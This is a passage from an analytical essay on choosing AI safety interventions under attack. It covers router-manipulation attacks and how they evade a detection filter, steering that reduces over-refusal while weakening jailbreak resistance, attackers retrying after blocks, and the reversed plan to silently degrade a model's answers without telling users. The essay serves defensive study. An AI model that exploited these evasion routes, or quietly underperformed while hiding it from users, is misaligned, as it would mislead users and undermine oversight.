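RerouteGuard also wrongly flagged about 4% of a separate set of difficult questions. The paper gives its average false positive rate as below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. If one message in a thousand is manipulated, a filter that catches all of them but flags 2.5% of the rest produces about 25 false alarms for each manipulated message. Blocking all flagged messages would then be a poor choice, and sending them to the strictest intervention would do less harm.

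The near-perfect detection also depends on attackers not knowing about the filter. When Zhang and colleagues adapted the attacks to evade it, RerouteGuard still stopped all those that used only its scores. Attacks that used the filter's internals succeeded 26% to 32% of the time, depending on the router, compared with 86% to 99% without a filter. An outside attacker would not normally have such access, so this is a deliberately hard test. But if the filter stopped 70% of manipulated requests and the rest all reached the light intervention in the example above, 9% of manipulated requests (0.3 × 30%) would still get through, compared with 2% if the operator always used the strict intervention.

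None of the detection tests used harmful requests. The researchers trained and tested the filter mainly against attacks that waste money by sending simple questions to the expensive model. The filter may work equally well against attacks that send requests to a less safe model, but the researchers didn't test this.

### Steering that passes ordinary tests

An operator has to test each intervention under attack to find the weakest one. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) studied activation steering that reduces over-refusal, such as refusing to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They tested five steering methods on four open models with two to eight billion parameters. For each method, they chose the strength and position that best got the model to answer harmless requests while still refusing harmful ones.

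The table shows results for the method most directly designed to preserve justified refusals. The method finds one direction in the model's activations for mistaken refusals and another for justified ones, subtracts from the first whatever it shares with the second, and removes the remainder from the activations. The figures are percentages before and after steering, calculated from the reported changes.

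| Model | Harmless but suspicious-sounding requests answered | Safe responses to harmful requests | Safe responses to harmful requests with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 93 | 97 → 94 | 55 → 30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84 → 91 | 88 → 93 | 60 → 48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 96 | 95 → 96 | 92 → 83 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 72 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 50 |

This intervention reduces resistance to jailbreaks on all four models. An operator who looked only at the first two columns of results would probably still approve it for all of them, because over-refusal falls on every model and safety on plain harmful requests improves on three and falls only slightly on the other. Across all five methods, the relative loss of jailbreak resistance ranged from 8% to 55%, and it was generally largest for the methods that reduced over-refusal the most. The steered models' fluency and their scores on knowledge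 and mathematics tests mostly held up, so those tests would not have revealed the problem either.

A jailbreak makes a harmful request's activations more like those of a harmless request, which may explain why a vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests also affects jailbreak prompts. The same similarity could mislead selectors that read activations, such as conditional activation steering and CAM-Steer.

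Goyal and Daumé point out that an operator could tune the steering on known jailbreaks, but that this may not protect against new ones. Their refusal experiments use small models and cover steering that makes a model more willing to answer. Steering toward refusal may not have the same weakness. Still, a selector that steered the model toward answering when a message sounded suspicious but appeared harmless would do so on the kind of message attackers try to imitate.

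### Remedies and their costs

Improving the weakest intervention raises the minimum protection, whichever intervention the selector chooses. However, honest users who get the light intervention also get a more cautious answer. The next table adds invented helpfulness figures to the earlier example and shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in ten independent tries.

| Policy | Harmful requests let through, 5% misrouted | The same, 80% misrouted | At least one success in ten tries, 80% misrouted | Harmless requests answered well |
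|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always strict | 2% | 2% | 18% | 80% |
| Selector, light intervention at 30% | 3.4% | 24.4% | 94% | 94% |
| Selector, light intervention at 5% | 2.15% | 4.4% | 36% | 90% |

A persistent attacker has a good chance of success even when the success rate is limited to 5% per request. Retrying helps because the model's answers vary and the attacker can change the wording. Even under the strict intervention, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is almost one in five. The operator therefore has to limit the number of attempts as well as their success rate.

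One way to limit an attacker's attempts is to keep the strict intervention for the rest of the conversation once the selector has chosen it. In the example, this lowers the attacker's chance of succeeding within ten tries from 94% to 62% with the original light intervention, and from 36% to 27% with the improved one. This doesn't help if the attacker can open a new conversation, unless the restriction applies to the whole account.

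Flags that last beyond one turn also harm honest users. If the selector wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, making each flag last for the rest of a 20-turn conversation raises the share of turns made worse from 1% to almost 10%.

Anthropic measured a performance loss of this kind on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test in which models complete programming tasks on a computer's command line. Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 without the additional safeguards, scored 88.0%, and Fable scored 84.3%. In 20.9% of Fable's runs, a classifier flagged something and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. If those runs account for the whole difference, they lost about 18 points on average. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% when it did every task from the start, 5.3 points below Mythos, so the interrupted tasks may have been unusually hard for it, or switching models partway may have lowered the scores. The Mythos score comes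 from 445 runs, so some of the difference could also be chance.

Lasting escalation may add little if detection is already good. Anthropic built an automated attacker that could return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. The attacker completed 73% of a set of short security tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8, but only 5% on Fable 5. Because the attacker could try again after a block, most of Fable 5's advantage in this test must come from recognizing the attacks.

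A check on the output applies whichever intervention the selector chose, so it gives some protection even when the selector is misled. If the check catches 80% of harmful answers, the light intervention lets through 6% instead of 30%, and the strict one 0.4% instead of 2%. These figures assume that messages that mislead the selector don't also lead to answers that mislead the check. If the check catches only 40% of harmful answers to manipulated messages, the light intervention lets through 18%.

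A check that reads only the answer gives an attacker less to manipulate, but it also has less information to tell a nurse's question from a poisoner's. Such checks can make a model less useful to honest users. In the comparison of eleven defenses, for example, LlamaGuard made Llama 3.1 8B much less accurate on health questions.

**A worst-case objective.** An operator can also change what it optimizes. Instead of the selector with the highest average outcome on past traffic, it can look for

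the d that maximizes the minimum, over P in 𝒫, of E_P[Y(d(X))]

where 𝒫 is a set of possible distributions of messages, including some in which attackers have adapted.

Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, and a harmful answer does as much damage as 2,000 well-answered requests do good. Per thousand requests, the original selector scores 871 on ordinary traffic, the selector with the improved light intervention scores 856, and always using the strict intervention scores 759. When attackers get 80% of harmful requests misrouted, the scores are 451, 811 and 759. An operator who maximizes the average score on past traffic would choose the original selector, while one who maximizes the worst-case score would choose the selector with the improved light intervention, even though it scores 15 points lower on ordinary traffic. That selector also has the higher average score if such attacks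 are under way more than 4% of the time.

The choice also depends on how harmful the failures are. If a harmful answer does five times as much damage, always using the strict intervention has the best worst case, 599 against 459 for the selector with the floor. This supports blocking whole categories for biological weapons. The main weakness is that someone has to specify 𝒫, and the guarantee doesn't cover attacks left out of it.

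If the selector picks at random, an attacker can't know which intervention to prepare for. Suppose one kind of attack succeeds 60% of the time against a safety instruction and 5% against steering, while another kind does the reverse. An attacker who can predict the selector's choice can always achieve 60%, but if the selector picks each intervention with equal probability, either kind of attack succeeds 32.5% of the time.

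Randomizing helps only when the interventions have different weaknesses. Tossing a coin between the original strict and light interventions lets through 16%, which is much worse than always being strict. An attacker who can retry will also eventually get the vulnerable intervention. Randomizing also means that two honest users with the same question may get different treatment for no reason the operator can explain.

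Adding selectors does not necessarily help. When Zhang and colleagues had four routers decide by majority vote, at least 99% of the attacks on simple questions still succeeded, because a message that misled one router usually misled the others.

### The dispute over invisible safeguards

An operator might also hide its interventions so that attackers can't tell which attempts have failed. Anthropic tried this when it released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The original system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), described a safeguard for requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialized chips. The safeguard would make the model less effective at this work, and Anthropic would not tell the user or switch models. Anthropic said it might do this by changing the prompt, using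 steering vectors, or applying parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights to change a model's behavior. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

Anthropic said it was concerned that the model could help other developers build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a ban has little effect on people willing to break it. Early prototypes of the safeguard had caused repeated reasoning failures in the model.

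The company reversed the decision within two days. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they already did in biology and security, and API users would get a reason for each refusal. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's statement. The company explained that "visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", and that making them robust takes time. It said invisible safeguards could be narrower, so it could release the model quickly with very few false positives. It called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized.

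The security argument for silent safeguards has some merit. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay that criticizes the policy, explains that many automated attacks improve by learning whether each attempt was blocked. A slightly worse answer is much harder to recognize as a failure than a notice is. Making the safeguards visible also had a drawback for honest users. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes the company's warning that they might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. One reader of the essay reported a switch to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine learning paper. The answers were good enough that the reader would not have detected the switch without the notice.

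Critics answered that hidden mistakes are harder to correct. Users had complained that earlier safeguards flagged too much, and according to the essay, those complaints made the classifiers more precise. People can't report a false alarm they don't know about, and nobody outside the company could check its claim that there were very few. The safeguard could also expand without anyone noticing. The loss of trust reached well beyond the 0.03% of traffic, because the essay's author and several friends who work on AI safety couldn't tell whether their own research would trigger the safeguard and hesitated to use the model at all.

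Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, made a similar point in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Lambert found the visible limits on biology and security frustrating but consistent, and asked why AI research did not have a similar classifier. Lambert thought that a model that becomes less capable without notifying its user is misaligned, and that the policy looked more like a way to protect a competitive position than a safety measure. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that the policy would not even slow frontier AI development, because Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own research while limiting everyone else.

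Some critics objected only to the secrecy. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* calls Anthropic's reasons for restricting this work legitimate but calls hiding the restriction a serious mistake. Anthropic kept the restriction and added a national security reason. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, the company did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips.

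It is also unclear how long an intervention would stay hidden. One commenter on the essay expected a well-funded competitor to learn to recognize the weakened answers within hours, while another doubted that anyone who had never seen the model's full ability could do this easily. Neither offered evidence. Ordinary users are probably the least able to detect a hidden intervention, since they have no reason to run systematic comparisons.

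Hiding an intervention also damages the data that an operator needs to improve its selector. If users don't know that the selector has weakened an answer, they may blame themselves or the model and never complain, so an operator relying on its logs will underestimate the harm from false alarms. An operator can instead keep the detector's rules secret but tell users when it has intervened. Attackers will still learn something from each notice, so the safeguard has to be more robust and will probably flag more harmless requests. Even so, telling users seems better than hiding the intervention for AI development, where Anthropic was uncertain how severe the risk was. The case for hiding it would be stronger for biological weapons, yet Anthropic had chosen visible fallbacks there from the start.
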